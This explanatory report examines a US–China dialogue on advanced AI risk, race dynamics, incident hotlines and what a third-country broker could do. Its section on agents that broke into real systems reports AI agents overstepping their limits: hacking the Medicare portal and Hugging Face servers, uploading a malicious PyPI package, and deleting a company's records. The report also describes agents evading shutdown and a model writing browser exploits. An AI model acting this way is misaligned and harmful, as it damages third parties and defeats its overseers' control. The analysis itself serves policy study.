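# US–China dialogue on advanced AI risk and the role a third country could play

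## What is meant by a US–China dialogue on AI risk, and by a third-country broker?

A US–China dialogue on AI risk is regular contact between the two governments about the harm that very capable AI could do, whichever country it comes from. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a standing dialogue and a line each side could use to warn the other of serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A third-country broker would be another state that helps the two talk or reach agreement. Britain's prime minister has offered his country as a broker.

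Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The American name can mislead because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, a narrow and partly hypothetical class, while the White House now uses the word for AI in general. The agenda therefore covers systems that people already use as well as ones that nobody has built.

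### Who builds the most capable models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, the leaders are American. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November with a score of 174. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The main Chinese challengers are Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. These are published as open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run or modify them.

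Analysts usually measure the Chinese lag as the time since an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Using this method, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and 29 more days had passed since then. Any lag measured this way rises between Chinese releases and drops at the next one.

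Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend more on which tests are used than on when they are run. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI used a method from school testing, which assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when θ = δ. It estimates θ and δ from all the recorded successes and failures. On the resulting scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, the best American model scored 1260 and DeepSeek's 800, so the American model's odds were roughly twelve times better. The two were almost level on a public mathematics contest, at 100% and 97%, but scored 78% and 44% on CAISI's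 own private programming test. Public tests can leak into training data, and developers choose which results to publish, so CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, even though it comes from one of the rival governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with older American ones on short tasks and on simulated attacks against a company network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate estimates for general ability and hacking.

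| Date in 2026 | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| May 29 | Best open-weight models since January | General capability index (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 16 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General progress index (Raschka) | 93 days |

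Some rankings show almost no gap between American and Chinese models, but a model can rank well with users and still be much weaker at hacking. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on rival answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title too quickly. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average.

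A fair estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is about three months on general tests and about six months on hacking. However, these comparisons include only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also treat the best open-weight model as the best Chinese model, which would be wrong if a Chinese company kept a stronger one to itself.

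The gap is far wider in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. Other countries are further behind than China in building models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean government count of notable models produced in 2025: 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean.

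That concentration makes the US and Chinese governments especially important, since each has legal power over the companies on its soil. In June 2026, a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts. No third government could have forced such a suspension of an American or Chinese frontier model.

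### The dangers at issue

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, might keep copying itself to rented computers after its developer has tried to shut it down. Researchers outside American laboratories share this worry. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection by researchers linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing, name loss of control among the risks that neither country can handle alone.

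Misuse by non-state actors means that criminals, terrorists or individuals use AI to do what once took the resources of a state. There is direct evidence of this risk. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users' machines, and a skilled attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. Epoch's researchers gave this task to China's GLM-5.3 in a sealed test environment. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help, by building web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not get the same result against Chrome.

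Open weights make misuse an international matter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and share copies. When either China or the United States permits such a release, criminals in the other country can get the model within a day.

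The remaining danger is military escalation between states. An AI system in a weapon or a cyber operation might act faster than its commanders intended, or in other ways they did not intend, and the other side might retaliate. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua researchers, argues that as systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. This is a reasoned concern, but Xiao cites no case in which it has happened.

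The dangers may look alike at first. Suppose the operator of a Chinese power grid finds an intruder in its network and traces it to servers in Virginia. The intruder could be an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, a criminal group using a downloaded model, or the American military. Any of these would be an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or its own unintended action. An incident channel is a standing line that lets one government quickly warn the other of such an event. Berkowitz notes that in September the White House did not specify which events would be serious enough for the new channel.

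### From exchanging information to accepting limits

"Cooperation with China on AI" can mean four quite different things, and they differ in how much each government gives up.

Exchanging information is the least demanding form of dialogue. Officials describe what worries them, how they test models or what went wrong in an incident, without promising to change what they do. The drawback is that a frank account of how a model failed may also show the other side what the model can do.

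A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a notification or an exchange of visits, that lowers the chance of misreading without limiting anyone's capabilities. An incident channel counts as one only if the governments commit to using it, for example by reporting within a day that an agent has escaped into foreign networks. The September announcement did not make clear what notifications each side would give.

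In parallel national action, each government regulates its own developers for its own reasons, and the rules resemble each other. Washington and Beijing might both require companies to test a model's hacking abilities before publishing its weights. Neither would owe the other anything, and either could repeal its rule. They would not need to meet, though meeting would help each learn what the other was doing. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Their understanding comes close to this type, because each leader could carry it out within his own arsenal and neither gained a right to inspect the other's.

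Under negotiated limits, each side accepts a restriction because the other does. The two countries might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid releasing the weights of models above some level of hacking skill. Such a deal needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. It also faces what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it after gaining power. If a secret breach could bring a lasting lead, a signed agreement gives little assurance. Sun Chenghao, another of the Tsinghua researchers, concedes that verification and distrust already hold back talks on nuclear weapons and AI, and recommends that the two countries start with less sensitive topics.

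An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to another. The fear that China would cheat is a serious argument against a cap on training but a weak one against a hotline, because a hotline involves little that either side could cheat on. The fear of giving away secrets applies to exchanges of information but barely to parallel domestic rules.

### Officials, experts and the tracks between them

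Diplomats classify talks by who attends. Track 1 is for officials, who can commit their governments. The first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, was Track 1, and so is the dialogue the two sides agreed to in 2026. Track 2 is for private experts such as scholars, company scientists and retired officers. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity, which lets them suggest an idea and disown it later.

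The longest-running example on AI and security is a Track 2 series between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It has met 14 times since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues, and has produced three reports on terminology. Shared terms matter because a promise to report "incidents" is empty if the Chinese and English words cover different events. Sun would also have Track 2 participants discuss which strategic systems, besides nuclear weapons, should always stay under human control, a question that officials are not ready for.

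Such talks cannot bind anyone, and it is hard to say how much they achieve. Xiao writes that they reduce misunderstanding, but Xiao's own institute runs them, and no outside measure backs the claim. Perhaps the best evidence in their favour is that they continued through years when relations between the governments were bad.

### What a third country might do

Most candidates for broker are middle powers, states that have real diplomatic influence or technical strength but cannot match the United States or China in AI. They could offer three kinds of help, which people often treat as one.

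Good offices are help limited to providing a venue, carrying messages or bringing the sides together. They require little of the third country and give it little influence. Switzerland hosted the May 2024 talks. A host in that position supplies a room, visas and security, and has no say in what the delegations discuss.

A mediator or broker goes further and helps to shape the terms. At Camp David in 1978, President Jimmy Carter and his staff wrote repeated drafts of an agreement between Egypt and Israel and took each to both delegations for comment. A mediator on AI would need people who understand the technology well enough to propose, for instance, a definition of "incident" that both governments could accept.

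A monitor checks whether the parties are keeping an agreement they have already made. After the Korean armistice of 1953, officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia checked whether either side was bringing in forbidden reinforcements. They had not written the armistice, and a monitor need not have been a mediator. Monitoring an AI agreement would depend on access to the models. AISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking anyone in Beijing because the weights were public. To inspect an unreleased model, a monitor would need consent from the American or Chinese company that holds it, or from that company's government.

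The first question is whether the United States and China need direct contact about AI at all, given that each could regulate its own companies and watch the other from a distance. The second is what a third country could add if they do. A broker has a role only if the two countries need to talk, and even then they may not want one if they can talk easily by themselves.

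## Why might two rivals need a direct channel on AI?

Rivals might need a direct channel on AI mainly because of two problems that separate national regulation may not solve. First, in a race, how careful a country wants to be depends on how careful it expects its rival to be. Second, when an AI agent accidentally breaks into a foreign network, the victim may conclude that someone sent it on purpose.

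### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of the AI race, describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

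A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds one first. The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if that exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

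With μ = 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance rises to 80%. If the two enemies hated each other half as much, they would take full precautions. The 50% result is so bad because both teams would rather they both took full precautions, since each would still win half the time, but neither can bring that about alone.

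### A game between two states

A simpler game shows where talking might help. Two states each choose to be cautious or fast. A fast state is racing in the sense used by *Against racing to AGI* (2025), meaning that its decisions about AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI before anyone else. Each fast state adds a probability p of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 20 points. All the numbers are invented. The table gives one state's expected payoff, and the game is the same for the other state.

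| | Other state is cautious | Other state is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 8 | 1 − 20p |
| **Fast** | 10 − 20p | 5 − 40p |

Going fast subtracts 20p from a state's payoff whatever its rival does. It also adds 2 points if the rival is cautious (10 instead of 8) or 4 points if the rival is fast (5 instead of 1). So going fast is the better choice against a cautious rival only if p is below 0.1, and against a fast rival only if p is below 0.2.

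When p is below 0.1, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. At p = 0.05, a fast state gets 9 instead of 8 if the other is cautious, and 3 instead of 0 if the other is fast. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although each would get 8 if both were cautious.

When p is above 0.2, a state does better by being cautious, whatever its rival does. At p = 0.25, for example, a state facing a cautious rival gets 5 if it moves fast and 8 if it is cautious. Against a fast rival, it gets −5 if it moves fast and −4 if it is cautious.

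Between the two boundaries, each state prefers caution if the other is cautious and speed if the other is fast. If p is 0.15 and the other state will be cautious with probability q, caution has an expected value of 8q − 2(1 − q) and speed has an expected value of 7q − (1 − q). Caution is therefore the better choice if the other state is more than 50% likely to be cautious. In general, this threshold is 2 − 10p, so it falls from 90% when p is 0.11 to 10% when p is 0.19.

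In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in effect put q at zero when he said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In the middle band, this belief is self-fulfilling. A government that puts q at zero is right to race, and if Beijing reasons the same way, each side's racing confirms the other's pessimism.

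### What talking could change

When p is below 0.1, promises achieve little, because a state that has promised caution still does better by going fast. An enforceable deal would help both states, but talking does not enforce one. Above 0.2, no promise is necessary. Talk about intentions therefore matters mainly between 0.1 and 0.2, where a state has no reason to cheat once it trusts its rival. At p = 0.15, for example, joining the rival in caution gives a payoff of 8, while exploiting the rival's caution gives 7.

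Even there, a promise to be careful is not enough. A state that plans to race would make the same promise, because it gets 7 instead of −1 if its rival is cautious. Visible conduct is more convincing. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, the Trump administration built a licensing system for frontier models in 2026 and kept its terms secret. That system may improve safety, but Beijing cannot see any restraint it imposes, so its estimate of q will barely change.

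Talks could also change what each side believes about p. Suppose Washington thinks p is 0.05, Beijing thinks it is 0.15, and each knows the other's view. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing expects this and races too, because by its own estimate it gets −1 from racing and −2 from caution. If Beijing could persuade Washington that 0.15 was right, mutual caution would become possible. If both came to believe 0.25, they would slow down even without an agreement.

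In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) proposes a joint committee that could do this job. Its officials and experts would maintain a list of warning signs in AI models, such as power-seeking behaviour. Shared tests would matter because a state that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the danger. Wong also cites a forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. Hinton's figure covers everything that might happen over that period, while p is only the risk that one fast state adds, so the forecast does not show that p falls in the middle band of the game.

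Discussing some topics, such as capabilities, could make matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. For the two bitter enemies above, full information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees its rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, hiding new capabilities for a while makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before anybody notices.

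The difference is timing. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once and cannot react, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can speed up if the other does, so each can use information to punish a breach. The second assumption fits two governments better because AI development goes on for years. Still, officials would be wise to discuss dangers and precautions before comparing who is ahead.

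### How far to trust the game

The three bands also appear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so they are not an artifact of the chosen numbers. In that model, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. At low risk the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and "pacing" (keeping to the speed of safety research) are both stable, and at high risk universal racing is no longer stable. In one intermediate-risk example, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns 0.3396 on the model's profit scale if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to rule out slowing down first. The model is about companies, though, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that it might also apply to the United States and China.

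*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models trust by letting each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either race or stop immediately. Better monitoring can backfire here, because a firm that will quickly learn if its rival stops may wait for that instead of stopping first.

The result for the top band is less certain than the others because it assumes that a second fast state adds as much risk as the first. If catastrophe is instead equally likely whether one state races or both do, then against a fast rival caution yields 1 − 20p and speed yields 5 − 20p, so speed is better for any p. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the fear of coming second can make rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. If that is right,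 danger alone will not slow either side, and assurance about the other side matters at high risk too, which strengthens the case for contact.

The payoffs are guesses, because nobody has measured them. If the reward for racing alone rose from 10 to 12, the middle band would disappear, and states would race below 20% and hold back above it. Donald Trump talks as if the reward were larger still. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he said in July, in remarks that GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes and criticises. If a catastrophe meant losing 200 points instead of 20, however, the boundaries would drop to 1% and 2%. The game also leaves out sabotage and lasting shifts in power. It helps show what kind of disagreement matters, but it can't be used to calculate what either country should do.

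Neither country is a single player. American and Chinese laboratories race domestic rivals as well as each other. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Companies within one industry face the same middle-band problem as the two countries. A president who promises caution abroad has to impose it on several companies at home, each with its own reasons to hurry. So caution is probably harder than it looks in the two-player game.

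### Agents that broke into real systems

The second argument for a direct channel holds even if the two countries are not in a race. In 2026, four American companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into outsiders' computers.

One of the victims was the Australian government. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The news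 took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, by which time the breach was three months old.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been taken (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but he called the delay "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

A more serious attack came in July, when OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI did not notice until well after the attack was under control and the FBI knew about it. Another group of OpenAI agents had hijacked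 a German wiki earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters published the story, according to Nolan (2026).

Anthropic, Meta and Google have all had incidents that began in hacking exercises meant to stay offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on July 30, and the company later found a fourth, from January. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Because a real company had the same name as the fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked it and deleted some of its records.

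Meta's model also got online through a testing partner's mistake and hacked another company, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by the security firm Irregular. It used public information and guessed passwords, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026). It reportedly took no data (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google confirmed the break-ins four months later.

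These cases show that an AI agent can attack a third party without orders from anyone, and that its developer may find out after everyone else. No international crisis followed, but Australia is an American ally, and Albanese had little reason to suspect an American operation. A Chinese minister who found the same agent in a Chinese health portal would have good reason to suspect one.

Such suspicion would have some basis, because governments do order attacks of this kind. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran largely on its Claude model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's report, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the danger of misunderstanding and escalation grows if either government believes the other is ahead in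 AI and the two have no dialogue. That is one analyst's judgement, but a government that already fears it is losing will surely interpret an unexplained break-in less charitably.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a government network and think there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning in 80% of accidents and, as a cover story, in 20% of attacks. Out of 100 such intrusions, warnings would come with 6 of the 30 attacks and 56 of the 70 accidents. So if the officials receive a warning, the chance that the intrusion was an attack falls from 30% to 6 in 62, or about 10%.

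If no warning comes, 24 attacks and 14 accidents remain, so the chance of an attack is 24 in 38, or about 63%. Once a channel exists, the lack of a warning is also evidence about whether an incident was an attack or an accident.

This result depends on Washington sending warnings in 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks. If it also sent them in 80% of attacks, warnings would accompany 24 attacks and 56 accidents. The chance that a warning came with an attack would then be 24 in 80, or 30%, which is the officials' starting estimate. Because the warning would be equally likely in either case, officials would learn nothing from it about which one they faced, however often warnings came or how sincere they sounded.

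A channel leaves average suspicion at 30%, lowering it in 62 cases and raising it in the other 38. Whether this prevents mistaken retaliation depends on how suspicious the victim must be before it retaliates. Without the channel, a government that retaliates at 25% suspicion would respond to all 100 intrusions, 70 of which are accidents. With it, that government would respond to only 38, of which 14 are accidents. A government that waits for 50% suspicion would never retaliate without the channel, but with it would respond to the same 38 intrusions, 24 of them real attacks and 14 accidents.

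Assuming that Washington would warn Beijing of 80% of accidents is also optimistic. A government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it or have not noticed, and OpenAI took until August to record a breach from June. If Washington gave a warning in only 20% of accidents and 5% of attacks, a warning would still lower suspicion of an attack to about 10%, but silence would raise it only to about 34%. Silence becomes dangerous when the victim overestimates what the other government can see. Chinese officials who assumed the 80% rate would put the chance of an attack at 63% after an innocent silence. Two countries that set up a channel, as Washington and Beijing agreed to do in September, would therefore need to tell each other how much companies must report to their own government, and how fast.

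A government could lie in its warnings, and if lying worked, it would soon send one with every attack, which would make the warnings worthless. But a spy who announces a break-in has usually ruined it, so a warning that arrives before the victim has found anything deserves more belief than one that arrives afterwards. It also helps if the victim can check the details. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described how the agent had got in and which kinds of files it had read, and offered supporting evidence. An invented account of that sort would be harder to sustain, and a government caught in one would find its next warning ignored.

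Officials can also mislead without lying, because the diplomat on the line may not know what the intelligence services are doing. An incident can also be partly ordered and partly accidental. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AISI found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised and potentially harmful actions against real people during its own security tests. Nobody had ordered the intrusions, but a government had ordered the tests, so a foreign victim might not be reassured.

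Companies can warn victims without help from diplomats, as OpenAI did. The Australian case suggests why that may not be enough, because OpenAI's message went to a public inbox and officials in Canberra then worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready. A line between governments, like the Moscow–Washington hotline in nuclear matters, delivers a warning to someone who understands it and can act on it privately, though it would not have shortened the 83 days that passed before OpenAI sent its email.

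Warning a rival quickly carries a risk, because early explanations are often wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. By September, after more thorough tests, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, that they had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real, and that its own claims about what the models believed had been too strong. If Washington had passed the July explanation to Beijing, the correction could have made it look like a cover story. A first warning is safer if it includes only what the sender knows, such as which systems the agent reached and whether it is still running, and leaves the cause for later.

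## Does the case grow stronger or weaker once very capable systems exist?

Very capable AI would give the two governments better reasons to talk but also make a bargain harder to keep. Incidents make the dangers easier to see, and faster progress leaves less time to set up contact after something goes wrong. But a country with a large lead has less reason to accept limits, and a country that expects to fall far behind may prefer to act while it still can.

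### Warnings and speed

Before 2026, officials who wanted to discuss AI agents attacking strangers' computers mostly had to rely on hypotheticals. The break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face gave them real cases, and leaders seem to have noticed. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September meeting.

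Fear of losing persisted, though. That same week Trump posted about who would win the AI race, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised his instincts.

Diplomacy also moves more slowly than the technology. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. Participants in the Tsinghua–Brookings series have been working on shared terms for years. Governments that began such work only after a disaster would probably finish it too late.

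### How far AI speeds up AI research

How much time diplomats have depends partly on whether AI accelerates its own development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for the extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

The companies describe this as close but do not claim to have achieved it. On June 4, Anthropic published a report on its progress towards AI that builds itself. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* considered the report more important than the company's public fights with Washington that month. Anthropic wanted every laboratory, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, but its critics were not convinced, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported. By September, Amodei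 (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If a project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, a little over twice as fast. Even if the coding took no time, 40 days of choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results would remain. For a much larger gain, AI would have to speed up that work too. Amodei and other insiders can see whether this is happening, but they have a commercial interest in how powerful their products seem.

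If AI greatly sped up research, a lead of a few months would represent much more progress. The American lead is currently about three months, or three months of progress at today's pace. If AI made American research ten times faster while Chinese research stayed at its current pace, the United States would make 30 months of progress, by today's standard, in the next three months.

### Calls to slow down together

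In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that neither companies nor countries want to slow down alone, and the tools for doing it together do not exist.

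ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to a security incident at OpenAI, but the signatories said they signed it because they were worried that automated research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

The statement does not mention China, but an international effort without China would leave out the main competitor. Amodei's September essay has the same difficulty. It calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities, but also warns that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

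The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone. If American developers stopped improving their models and China kept its present pace, a three-month lead would last three months. If they worked at half speed, it would last six. Leavy's objection that a slowdown is a gift to China is therefore reasonable against a long American slowdown that China does not join, but much weaker against a short one or one that both countries can verify.

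Beijing may also doubt Anthropic's motives in calling for a slowdown. CFR recounts a report that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese official who knew of the report might see Anthropic's appeal as an attempt to protect an American advantage, so the proposal would need more than the company's word to be credible.

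### Why the country behind may not wait

A country may also attack because it is falling behind, even when both sides would prefer a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) traces this to the same commitment problem that hinders negotiated limits.

Suppose a follower has a 45% chance of winning a conflict with the leader today, but the leader is about to build much stronger AI that will cut that chance to 15%. The whole stake is worth 1, and each side loses 0.10 in a conflict, whoever wins.

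| Outcome | Follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict now | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |
| Conflict later | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 |
| A 40/60 split that both sides keep | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both sides would prefer the 40/60 split to a conflict now. But once the leader has its new AI, it can get 0.75 by fighting, so it will not accept 0.60 and would concede at most 0.25. The follower expects this and acts now, because it can get 0.35 by fighting now but at most 0.25 later.

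In general, if the follower's chance of winning falls from p₁ to p₂ and conflict costs each side c, acting now is worth p₁ − c to the follower and the best later offer is p₂ + c. The follower does better by acting now when the shift in power is larger than the joint cost of conflict (p₁ − p₂ > 2c). Here the shift is 0.30 and the joint cost is 0.20, so the condition is met. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism can explain preventive wars, first strikes and fights over territory that brings military advantage.

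Neither side in this example misunderstands the other. Fearon points out that the follower fears the peace it will have to accept once the leader is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack. American assurances of good intentions would therefore not solve the problem, even if they were sincere and Beijing believed them.

A binding limit on the leader could solve this problem without necessarily making the two sides equal. If the limit kept the follower's later chance at 25% instead of 15%, the leader might concede up to 0.35, as much as the follower could get by acting now.

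A slower shift would also help, because the leader could compensate the follower before the balance changed. In the example, if 14% of the stake's total value accrued before the shift, the leader could make waiting worthwhile for the follower by handing over all of it. That might be possible over a decade, but there would be much less to hand over in a few months, which is why a sudden acceleration in AI research would be so dangerous.

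Waiting also becomes more attractive when both sides would lose more by fighting. If each side lost 0.15, their combined loss would equal the shift. Both would lose far more than that in a nuclear war, so the example is a poor guide to whether China and the United States would go to war over AI. It applies better to actions that would cause smaller losses, such as a cyberattack on a data centre.

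The drop to 15% is an assumption, and people disagree about whether AI could cause anything like it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that China has stayed only months behind the US, could probably steal a leading model, and might keep a nuclear deterrent that AI cannot disable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. Neither view has been tested, so the governments' beliefs may matter more than which view is right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

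Beijing could act early without attacking the United States. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that China might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, target weak points in the chip supply chain, or merge its AI companies into a national champion. It urges Washington to seek a deal before China has fully mobilised its industry.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use this temptation to act early as a source of stability. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation, but under MAIM rivals act before the project succeeds.

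The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that no rival would trust its promise not to. A project that went out of control would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a motive for sabotage. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on poorly secured laboratories, fragile chip supply chains and huge data centres that are hard to hide underground. A government that expects sabotage should then hold back from seeking sole control.

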